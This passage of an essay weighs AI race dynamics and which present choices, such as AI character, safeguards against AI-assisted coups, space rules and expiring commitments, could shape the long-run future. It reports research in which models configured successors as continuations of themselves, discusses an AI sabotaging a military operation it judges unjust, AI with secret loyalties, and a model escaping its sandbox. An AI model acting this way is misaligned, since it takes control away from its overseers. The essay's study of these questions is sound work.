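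Governments have so far agreed on less than companies have. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. These measures may make AI safer, but none limits how fast anyone develops it. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet working by mid-November, and that the United States had just signed a declaration with nine other countries to protect their AI supply chains. China complained about closed groups in response.

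This record contradicts the idea that competition forces every company to go as fast as it can. It doesn't contradict the Mechanize founders, who said that barriers would delay the stream but not stop it, because all of these pauses lasted only weeks or months. Some may have been in the companies' own interest, since a model that breaks out of its sandbox endangers the firm that owns it. No company or country has given up a large advantage for years while a rival pressed on, which would be a better test.

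### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither rushed. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this view may be too gloomy. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

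To decide what to do, the country also has to value the worlds that might follow. Suppose a world it leads is worth 1, a world its rival leads 0.2, a shared world 0.6 and extinction 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of building advanced AI first. The table shows what the country can expect.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.29 |

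If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, but if the rival goes slowly, the country does better to go slowly as well, even without a treaty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to give up. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other, so a government that announces its rival will certainly cheat can help make that true.

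The result depends on how much each side dislikes the other. If a world led by the rival is worth nothing and a shared world is worth 0.5, going slowly together is worth 0.45. Rushing is then better whatever the other side does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. With Carlsmith's risk figures and a shared world worth halfway between the other two, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once a world led by the rival is worth about 11% of a world led by one's own side.

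If competition leads to the same long-run future whoever wins, then winning makes no difference to that future, and only survival matters. Going slowly together gives a 90% chance of reaching it, while rushing alone gives 50%. People who expect this convergence therefore have less reason than anyone else to race for the sake of the distant future. They may still care a great deal about which government they and their grandchildren live under.

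Carlsmith also warns that real governments may not play either game. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush no matter what others do, and it won't want an agreement.

### What a delay could change

Grace describes a habit of treating a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all. Borretti rejects the argument that something may as well happen today because it will happen eventually, pointing out that everyone dies eventually and that this is no reason to die now.

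Both are right about the route, but the destination is less straightforward, because a world that delays advanced AI is still competitive. States and firms still gain and lose ground, only more slowly. If somebody builds AI after a 50-year delay and competition then produces the same winners, the delay has only postponed the destination by 50 years. A delay changes the destination only if it becomes permanent or the world is different by the time AI arrives.

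A delay could well change the outcome. By the time AI is built, researchers might have learned how to give it the goals they intend, rival governments might have found ways to check on each other, or another country might have taken the lead. Even OpenAI's pause in September, which can't have lasted more than a month, gave it time to find and fix flaws in its defences. But anyone who thinks a delay helps for these reasons has accepted that safety research, treaties or leadership can change the destination. Those are choices about how to build AI, and according to step 5 they don't matter. Someone who defends step 5 can therefore count only a permanent refusal to build AI as a choice that matters, and competition makes that kind of refusal the least likely.

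Another reason to reject step 5 is that the chance of survival would matter even if every surviving civilisation reached the same destination. That chance depends on how AI is built as well as whether it is built. In Carlsmith's example, the same technology carries a 10% risk when countries take their time and a 50% or 60% risk when they hurry. Strict convergence could weaken this point, since AI systems that had killed off humanity might themselves evolve into whatever was going to win. But the point would stand if the catastrophe left neither people nor AI systems to compete.

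The timing of AI also matters for people alive today. About 60 million people die every year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more people die. But each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, so a year's delay would save lives overall if it lowered the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, so a delay would need to lower the risk from AI by only 0.1 percentage points a year. He thinks it could easily do that for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

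If only people alive today count, the best pause is shorter. Carlsmith discusses a recent analysis by Bostrom, who concludes that on this basis a pause of a few years is about the longest that makes sense, even if AI is very dangerous at the start. The best length depends on how fast the danger falls. If two years of work halve the danger and the next ten years barely change it, most people would gain from ending the pause after two.

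The Mechanize founders also care about the route, although their essay is about inevitability. They want to hurry because full automation could bring medical cures to billions of people now alive. So how people share the gains matters. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed there was a two-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 100 years, which would leave most people dependent on investments, welfare or charity. Whether they get any of those is also a choice. The route could also be long. If it takes a thousand years, and ten billion people at a time live to be a hundred, a hundred billion people will live before civilisation reaches the destination, which is not far short of the number of humans born so far.

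### Comparing building with steering

Borretti comes close to asserting step 5. He thinks that once AI makes human workers unnecessary, no law or institution can protect people for long, because they'll have no power to defend it. He calls this a problem without a solution, so in his view the only answer is not to build superintelligence. But he makes no claim about where competition leads in the very long run, and says nobody can control what the world looks like in a million years. The Mechanize founders speak of one real choice but think it affects only the date. So step 5 is better treated as an inference someone might draw from the argument from competition than as a position these writers hold.

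To test the inference, suppose that extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and competition then leads to a future worth 0.3, building AI is worth 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. Suppose that never building it is worth 0.25, and that there may be a better destination, worth 0.6 instead of 0.3. Reaching that destination would raise the value of building AI by another 0.27, to 0.54.

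Now imagine a small group that can work on either problem. If it works on the decision to build, it raises the chance of the right decision by a hundredth of a percentage point. If it works on steering, and if steering is possible at all, it raises the chance of the better destination by the same amount. Let q be the probability that steering is possible. Steering is the better use of the group's time if

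q × 0.27 > 0.27 − 0.25

which is true when q is more than about 7%. Somebody could be more than 90% sure that competition fixes the destination and still do more good, on these figures, by trying to change it. The reason is that building and not building are worth nearly the same, while the two destinations are far apart.

The figures are invented, and using different ones would change the answers. Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the rest as they were.

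| What changes | Value at stake in building | Value at stake in steering | Steering wins if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.27 | 7% |
| The better destination adds only 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Effort does a tenth as much for steering | 0.02 | 0.027 | 74% |
| AI brings a 50% risk of extinction | 0.10 | 0.15 | 67% |
| AI brings a 90% risk of extinction | 0.22 | 0.03 | never |
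| A refusal to build has a 10% chance of lasting | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.7% |

The risk of extinction makes the most difference. If AI will probably kill everyone, not building it is much better, and there is little point in improving a future that probably won't happen. People who disagree about whether to work on stopping AI or on shaping it may therefore disagree mainly about the danger, and hardly at all about competition. The starting figures also assume that somebody will build AI. If the chance of that is only 50%, steering is worth half as much to the group, and q has to be above 15%.

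None of this shows that building AI is the only choice that matters. Even with a 90% risk of extinction, steering is worth something as long as q is above zero and effort makes some difference. It is worth less than preventing AI, so prevention is the most important choice. Step 5 requires q to be exactly zero, and the evidence about bacteria, keyboards and slavery can't justify anything close to that certainty.

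In the last row, competition undoes a refusal to build nine times in ten. Whatever makes q small probably also makes a refusal less likely to last. If the same pressure leaves a refusal and a better destination equally likely to last, steering is worth 13.5 times as much as refusing (0.27 divided by 0.02), however small that likelihood is, because it cancels out of the comparison. To reverse that result, someone would have to show that a ban on AI is at least 13.5 times as likely to last as any improvement in how people build it.

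The group also has to know which way to push. If it has a 60% chance of making the better destination more likely and a 40% chance of making it less likely, it loses four-fifths of the expected benefit, and q has to be above 37%. The group may also be wrong about whether to build. With values as close as 0.27 and 0.25, a drop in the chance of survival from 90% to 80% would make building the worse option. If the group is equally unsure about both, the threshold for q returns to 7%, but whatever it works on will do a fifth as much good.

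## Which choices made now could predictably lead to a better future?

A choice made now can improve the long run only if competition doesn't undo it and the people making it can tell which option is better. MacAskill gives the fullest list of candidate choices in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Some would keep civilisation's options open, and others would put it on a better path if it has to commit to one. He hasn't examined them in depth, and he expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful.

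### Which kind of AI comes first

The choice Grace described between starting with brain emulations and starting with language models is mostly gone. Emulations could come first now only if governments held back every other route to advanced AI until brain science caught up, which could take decades. In practice, the choice has become part of the larger choice about whether to slow AI down.

It is also unclear whether starting with emulations would be better. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the kinds of digital people that come first could matter enormously, and that hardly anyone discusses the question. He worries that countries able to copy digital people without limit would be under pressure to multiply and expand as fast as they could, and that one person's copies could end up ruling much of the galaxy. Emulations would start with human values,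 but possibly those of whoever had enough power to go first.

### The character of AI systems

Developers have much more say over how AI built on language models behaves. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines character as the stable dispositions, such as honesty, obedience or altruism, that shape what an AI does in ethically significant situations. It compares the companies that choose these dispositions to an employer hiring humanity's whole future workforce.

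People's character has sometimes mattered a great deal in situations where an AI might have done as it was told. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm and didn't pass it on, although the rules required him to. During the attempted coup of 1991, Soviet special forces refused an order to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering, and the coup collapsed.

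An AI's character could affect the long run in two ways. Later systems could inherit it, or it could determine the outcome of a single event with lasting results, such as an attempted coup. In the second case, the character itself doesn't have to survive. MacAskill and Davidson expect most of the benefit of work on AI character to come before superintelligence, and say only that such work today might affect what superintelligence is like.

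They take seriously the objection that customers and armies may want AI that obeys, and that companies selling anything else may lose business to competitors. In one of their examples, a model with exemplary character sabotages a military operation it considers unjust, and a competitor's obedient model takes its place. Users can also get round a model's character by dividing up a task or retraining the model.

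Their best reply is that constitutional crises are so rare that a company loses few sales by making its AI refuse to help one side carry out a coup. They also think the public could come to expect different things from AI. People used to AI with ethical commitments might be horrified by a model that helped with something unethical, while people used to AI as a tool might expect it to do anything legal. Companies would build whatever their customers expected, so these expectations could protect an AI's good character only as long as the customers were human.

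Competition probably already favours some values over others. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents fixed sets of human values and let them improve themselves repeatedly. Values that favoured openness to change raised the agents' scores on unseen data, while conservation values, the opposite type, lowered them below those of an agent with no values. The differences narrowed when agents could revise their own values, which is consistent with agents dropping values that held them back. Writing code is very different from competing for power, but a value that lowers performance in many kinds of work would be hard to keep.

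MacAskill wants some AI systems to care about doing whatever is actually good, without fixing in advance what that is. He argues that an AI with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning might correct its mistakes, while one with a slightly wrong moral view would probably try to preserve that view. An AI that cares about what is actually good could also give its users better advice, and if it ever took power from humanity, it might do something worthwhile with that power. He doubts that companies will build it, because they want predictable models that avoid controversy and because an AI that follows its own moral reasoning is harder to correct if the reasoning goes wrong. A commenter on *AI character is a big deal* also doubts that character training in general will reliably have close to the intended effect in unfamiliar situations, where most of the important decisions would arise.

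### Does character carry over to later models?

Models from the same developer resemble one another. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave the same 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families. For 21 of them, the model with the most similar answers came from the same family, compared with about five expected by chance. But the families have grown more alike over time. The prompts also came from standard tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, so the study doesn't measure what the models value.

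Studies of values also find differences between developers. Anthropic compared models on dilemmas that force a choice between two values and found that its own Claude models consistently gave more weight to ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity than other models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found systematic differences between providers, though it used a small sample of questions. It also found that more capable models were further from the average American's moral judgements whichever company made them, which looks more like a shared trend than something each company's models inherited separately.

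Some developers' models are also much less consistent than others. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored models on 40 personality traits and measured the largest gap between any two versions on each trait. The average gap for recent ChatGPT versions was 0.26, twice the figure for Gemini or for Anthropic's models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

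Even perfect consistency between models would be weak evidence of inheritance, because a company that wants honest models can train each one to be honest. The resemblance would then last only as long as the company wanted honest models. Experiments that change the training partway through are more informative.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes small simulated learners that learned good conduct from humans and then entered an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. In one test, their chance of breaking the rules rose from under 0.7% to 99.9%. Learners that kept revisiting all their earlier data almost never broke the rules. But when the task-only stage came first, a learner that revisited all its data still broke the rules about 10% of the time after ten times as much training on human conduct.

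In real language models, the result depends on what the later training rewards. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that a model trained to have compassion for animals lost much of it when later trained to be helpful, but kept it when later trained to code. This is discouraging because customers pay for helpfulness, although the experiment used only one fairly small model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that harmless, unrelated training also eroded good behaviour. The behaviour lasted better if the model had earlier gone through "midtraining", an extra stage of training on documents written to shape its values. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), some studies found that the effects of midtraining survived later training, while others found that they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason.

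These experiments continue training a single model. Values could also pass to a new model trained from scratch, because older models increasingly help build newer ones. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models to identify with different things, such as their goals, preferences or model family, without telling them to want anything. They then asked each model to configure a more capable successor. The original models handed control of the successor to the human operator in 96% of answers. Models that identified with their goals, preferences or family made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers. All versions usually tilted the successor's training data towards their own idea of what they were.

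The models gave multiple-choice answers to hypothetical questions and did not build anything. If they did behave this way in practice, their developers' choices, including mistakes, would be more likely to last.

Values might also pass between models without any model intending it. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers prompted one model to love cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes came to love cats too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests that models writing training data could embed their values in later models without anyone noticing. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when both models descend from the same one, as they often would within a company. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes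 the effect to LoRA, a method of retraining models with less compute. If that is right, the effect may not matter much for full-scale training.

None of these studies directly tests whether a developer's choice of character persists. To test this, researchers would have to give otherwise identical models different characters, let each help train several generations of successors under the same commercial pressure, and see whether the difference survived. There is good evidence that developers can give models distinct characters, but little evidence that those characters would last without someone maintaining them.

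### Preventing a seizure of power

The special forces' refusal to storm Yeltsin's building mattered because the plotters needed them, but plotters with an AI army might not need anyone's consent. MacAskill draws on an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who worry that AI systems could be loyal to a leader instead of an institution, that they could have secret loyalties nobody can detect, and that a small group could have sole access to the most powerful systems.

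Governments and companies could make a coup less likely by requiring AI to obey the law, testing it for hidden loyalties and limiting what even senior executives can do with it. Armies could help by buying AI from several suppliers and putting it under the oversight of more than one branch of government. Preventing one coup could have a very long-lasting effect, because a dictator with advanced AI might be able to stay in power indefinitely.

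Competition weakens safeguards against AI-assisted coups less than it weakens most others, because an army is no weaker abroad if its AI refuses to overthrow the government at home. Competition does undermine them when a government thinks it is losing a race and puts all its computers and researchers into one secret project, since that gives a few people the sole access that makes a coup possible.

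It is harder to stop autocracies abroad from getting ahead. Forethought's list includes speeding up AI in democracies and restricting exports to their rivals, but MacAskill concedes that some of the measures could contribute to an arms race. He doesn't want a single democracy to dominate either, because its rulers might stop answering to citizens whose work they no longer needed. He would prefer an international project, or allies with enough bargaining power to restrain the leading country. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already have some bargaining power, because the chip industry depends on what they supply and new factories take a long time to build.

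MacAskill's model of value provides an awkward argument for concentrating power. Suppose a great future requires four correct decisions. If four groups each independently have a 50% chance of getting theirs right, all four will be right about 6% of the time. A single ruler who has a 20% chance of getting everything right, and otherwise gets everything wrong, is more than three times as likely to produce a great future. But nobody knows how to pick that ruler, and people who seek power because they think they are the right choice have strong reason to doubt their own judgement. The calculation also assumes that failure has zero value. If a ruler who gets everything wrong would create a future worse than extinction, dividing the decisions among several groups may be much better.

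### Slowing the transition

Slowing down would delay many irreversible decisions at once. The pauses of 2026 show that companies can slow down briefly, but MacAskill is considering a period when AI improves itself and the economy might double every six months. A country that kept growing at that rate while its rival stood still would be 26% larger after two months and four times as large after a year. An agreement to go slowly therefore depends on how quickly each side can catch the other cheating.

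MacAskill thinks spying would reveal cheating fairly soon. He also expects political leaders to dislike such rapid change, since they have the most to lose from a new world order. If he is right about both, repeated dealings could keep the two sides cooperating. Limits on new chips or power stations would help, but better software alone could still greatly increase what AI can do.

One country could instead build up a large lead and then use it to slow down. It could keep humans involved in decisions, or choose not to pool all its companies' computers, though MacAskill estimates that pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the biggest training runs. But the country would have to race first, and its rivals would have to trust that it meant to slow down later. A country far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals could also rule them.

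### Rules for space

If star systems are easy to defend, the first division of space could last almost indefinitely, so setting rules for that division is one of the clearest ways to have a lasting effect. The rules could also matter much sooner. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without using force. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 700 years to grow a billionfold, but one that doubles every six months takes only 15 years.

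Forethought expects the default to be something like "seizers keepers", in which whoever reaches a space resource first owns it. MacAskill suggests banning large claims for now, or agreeing on limits that would take effect once the space economy reached 1% of the Earth's. A new treaty could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Few people would object today, because such travel is widely thought to be far off.

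This is also why the clause might fail. A country gives up nothing when it makes the promise, but keeping it may later mean giving up a billion Earths' worth of energy, and by then one signatory might be strong enough to ignore the others. The rules would have to hold when countries had the most to gain by breaking them. The rules might still help if they gave the weaker countries something definite to unite around before any of them fell too far behind.

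It is also hard to say what the rules should be. MacAskill doesn't know whether people should divide space equally, how much they should leave to future generations or to digital minds, or what owners should be free to do there. A critic of his series on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a treaty written now might be worse than one that superintelligent AI could help to write later. That is a much stronger objection to detailed rules for dividing the stars than to a temporary ban on taking them.

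### Commitments that expire

MacAskill proposes that major laws and institutions dealing with AI should lapse unless people renew them, either after a set number of years or, if events are moving very fast, after AI systems have done a set amount of computing. Thomas Jefferson had a similar idea. He thought that, because the earth belongs to the living, every constitution should expire after 19 years.

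His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date can therefore make it easier for rivals to agree, unlike most ways of steering the future.

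The long-run effect of an expiry date is less certain. The Intelsat countries could still bargain when their interim terms ended, but if one country became overwhelmingly powerful during a temporary agreement on AI, it could dictate the next one. An expiry date also removes good rules along with bad ones, so it suits questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have, much better than it suits a ban on using AI to stage a coup.

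### AI that improves judgement

Better judgement is one of the few things on the list that competition might encourage, because a government or company that makes fewer mistakes has an advantage. Forethought recommends developing AI for fact-checking, forecasting, diplomacy and advice to leaders sooner than the market would, and getting governments to use it. An independent agency could rate models on whether they improve their users' beliefs and decisions. Donors could also pay for AI to do large amounts of research on long-run questions as soon as it is good enough.

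However, competition rewards only some kinds of good judgement. It favours advice that helps users get what they want, which could make a dictator more effective without improving his aims. It may also favour AI that flatters users or persuades other people on their behalf. These tools can make the long-run future better only if people use them to think about their aims as well as their methods, and helping people think about their aims is less profitable.

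The example of voting suggests that institutions may not adopt a better way of making decisions even when one is known. Decades of research show that other systems represent voters' wishes better than plurality voting, in which each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Yet MacAskill knows of no major institution that has adopted these findings to a significant degree. Reforms meet resistance because a new voting system would change who holds power. AI might discover excellent ways of making decisions that meet the same resistance. So the way new institutions make decisions at the start, before anyone has a position to protect, may matter a good deal.

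### When the choices conflict

Karnofsky describes two views of advanced AI development. On the "caution" view, the worst outcomes come from building advanced AI too hastily, so it matters most that everyone slows down and cooperates. On the "competition" view, it matters most which governments and companies get there first. The two views can recommend opposite actions. For example, helping a relatively free country build AI faster looks valuable on the competition view but dangerous on the caution view.

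Whether one side should hurry to lead depends on how much worse the future would be if its rival led, and on how much extra risk hurrying creates. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, both sides are equally likely to lead, and a future led by the first side is worth 1. Hurrying raises that side's chance of leading from 50% to 60%. If a future led by the rival is worth 0.8, hurrying does more harm than good once it lowers the chance of survival by more than about 1.7 percentage points. If the rival's future is worth only 0.2, that threshold rises to about 9.4 points.

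Karnofsky takes both views seriously but expects people to give too much weight to competition, because beating a bad opponent is more exciting than preventing an accident and often more profitable. People also tend to be too sure which side is good. How hard it will be to make AI safe is also uncertain. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people who work on long-term risks from AI, some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others above 95%.

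He thinks some things are worth doing on either view, for example research on alignment and on the size of various risks, and helping governments become more inclusive and thoughtful. Safeguards against coups are probably also worthwhile on either view. They make a reckless race less tempting, because losing would be less frightening, and they make it safer for one's own side to win.

### Knowing which way is better

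The same forum critic thinks MacAskill gives good reasons to expect events this century to have lasting effects that could have gone otherwise, but no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. Predictability is the last of the three requirements MacAskill set out for Forethought, and without it the other two give cause for concern but don't show which choices would help. For example, a technology that lets people live forever could keep tyrants in power, or it could give people enough time to learn from their mistakes. Even protecting democracy could backfire if the surviving democracies quickly settled space and wasted it.

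The objection is overstated for some of the choices. People who seize power illegally are unlikely to rule wisely, though a coup could bring a wise ruler to power, and this judgement doesn't depend on a controversial theory of ethics. The objection is much stronger for the rights of AI systems. If people own digital minds that can suffer, the future could contain wrongdoing on an enormous scale, but if every digital mind gets a vote, they will soon outnumber humans and decide everything. MacAskill doesn't claim to know the right answer, and someone who campaigned for either extreme could easily make things worse.

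He replies that we should keep options open, which takes less foresight. A person who supports a temporary ban on claiming stars doesn't need to know how to divide them, only that people are likely to decide better later. Suppose people must choose between two permanent arrangements, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, and have a 55% chance of picking the better one today but a 75% chance in 30 years. Waiting is better unless the chance that somebody ruins everything in the meantime is above about 27%.

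That chance could be well above 27% if competition continues while everyone waits. The advantage of waiting also disappears if the people who decide later are no wiser, or if they know more but care less. Keeping options open for long requires someone with the power to stop others from closing them, and whoever has that power may be tempted to make the final decision too. This approach therefore relies on predictions about institutions instead of a prediction about which future is best. Predictions about institutions are easier to make and correct, but they can still be wrong.

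### Now or later

People today may have more influence than later generations, which is a reason to act now rather than leave the work to them, even if they will know more. AI researchers, for example, will lose most of their influence over companies once AI can do their jobs. The public hasn't yet decided how AI should behave. Few people work on the law of space, so it would take little effort to reach most of them.

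Suppose acting now has ten times as much effect as acting later, but people now have only a 60% chance of pushing in the right direction, compared with 90% later. If a push in the wrong direction does as much harm as a push in the right direction does good, acting now is worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2, and acting later is worth 1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8. But if people's chance of being right now is only 52%, barely better than a coin toss, acting now is worth 0.4, so it is better to do research now and act later.

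How long they could wait depends on when advanced AI arrives. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* (2025), MacAskill put the chance that AI would begin improving itself explosively within ten years at more than one in three. If the chance is exactly one in three and the risk is the same every year, there is a 10% chance that this happens by early 2028, an even chance by about 2042, and a 10% chance that it still hasn't happened by 2082. Even someone who accepts his estimate should therefore be ready both for a transition within a few years and for one two generations away.

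With such a wide range, it makes sense to start with the choices that people will soon be unable to make. Rules against using AI in a coup have to be in place before AI can carry one out, and people can revise them if AI takes longer than expected to reach that point. Habits and expectations about how AI behaves are already forming. Deciding how to divide the galaxy can wait, as long as nobody is allowed to start claiming parts of it before then.
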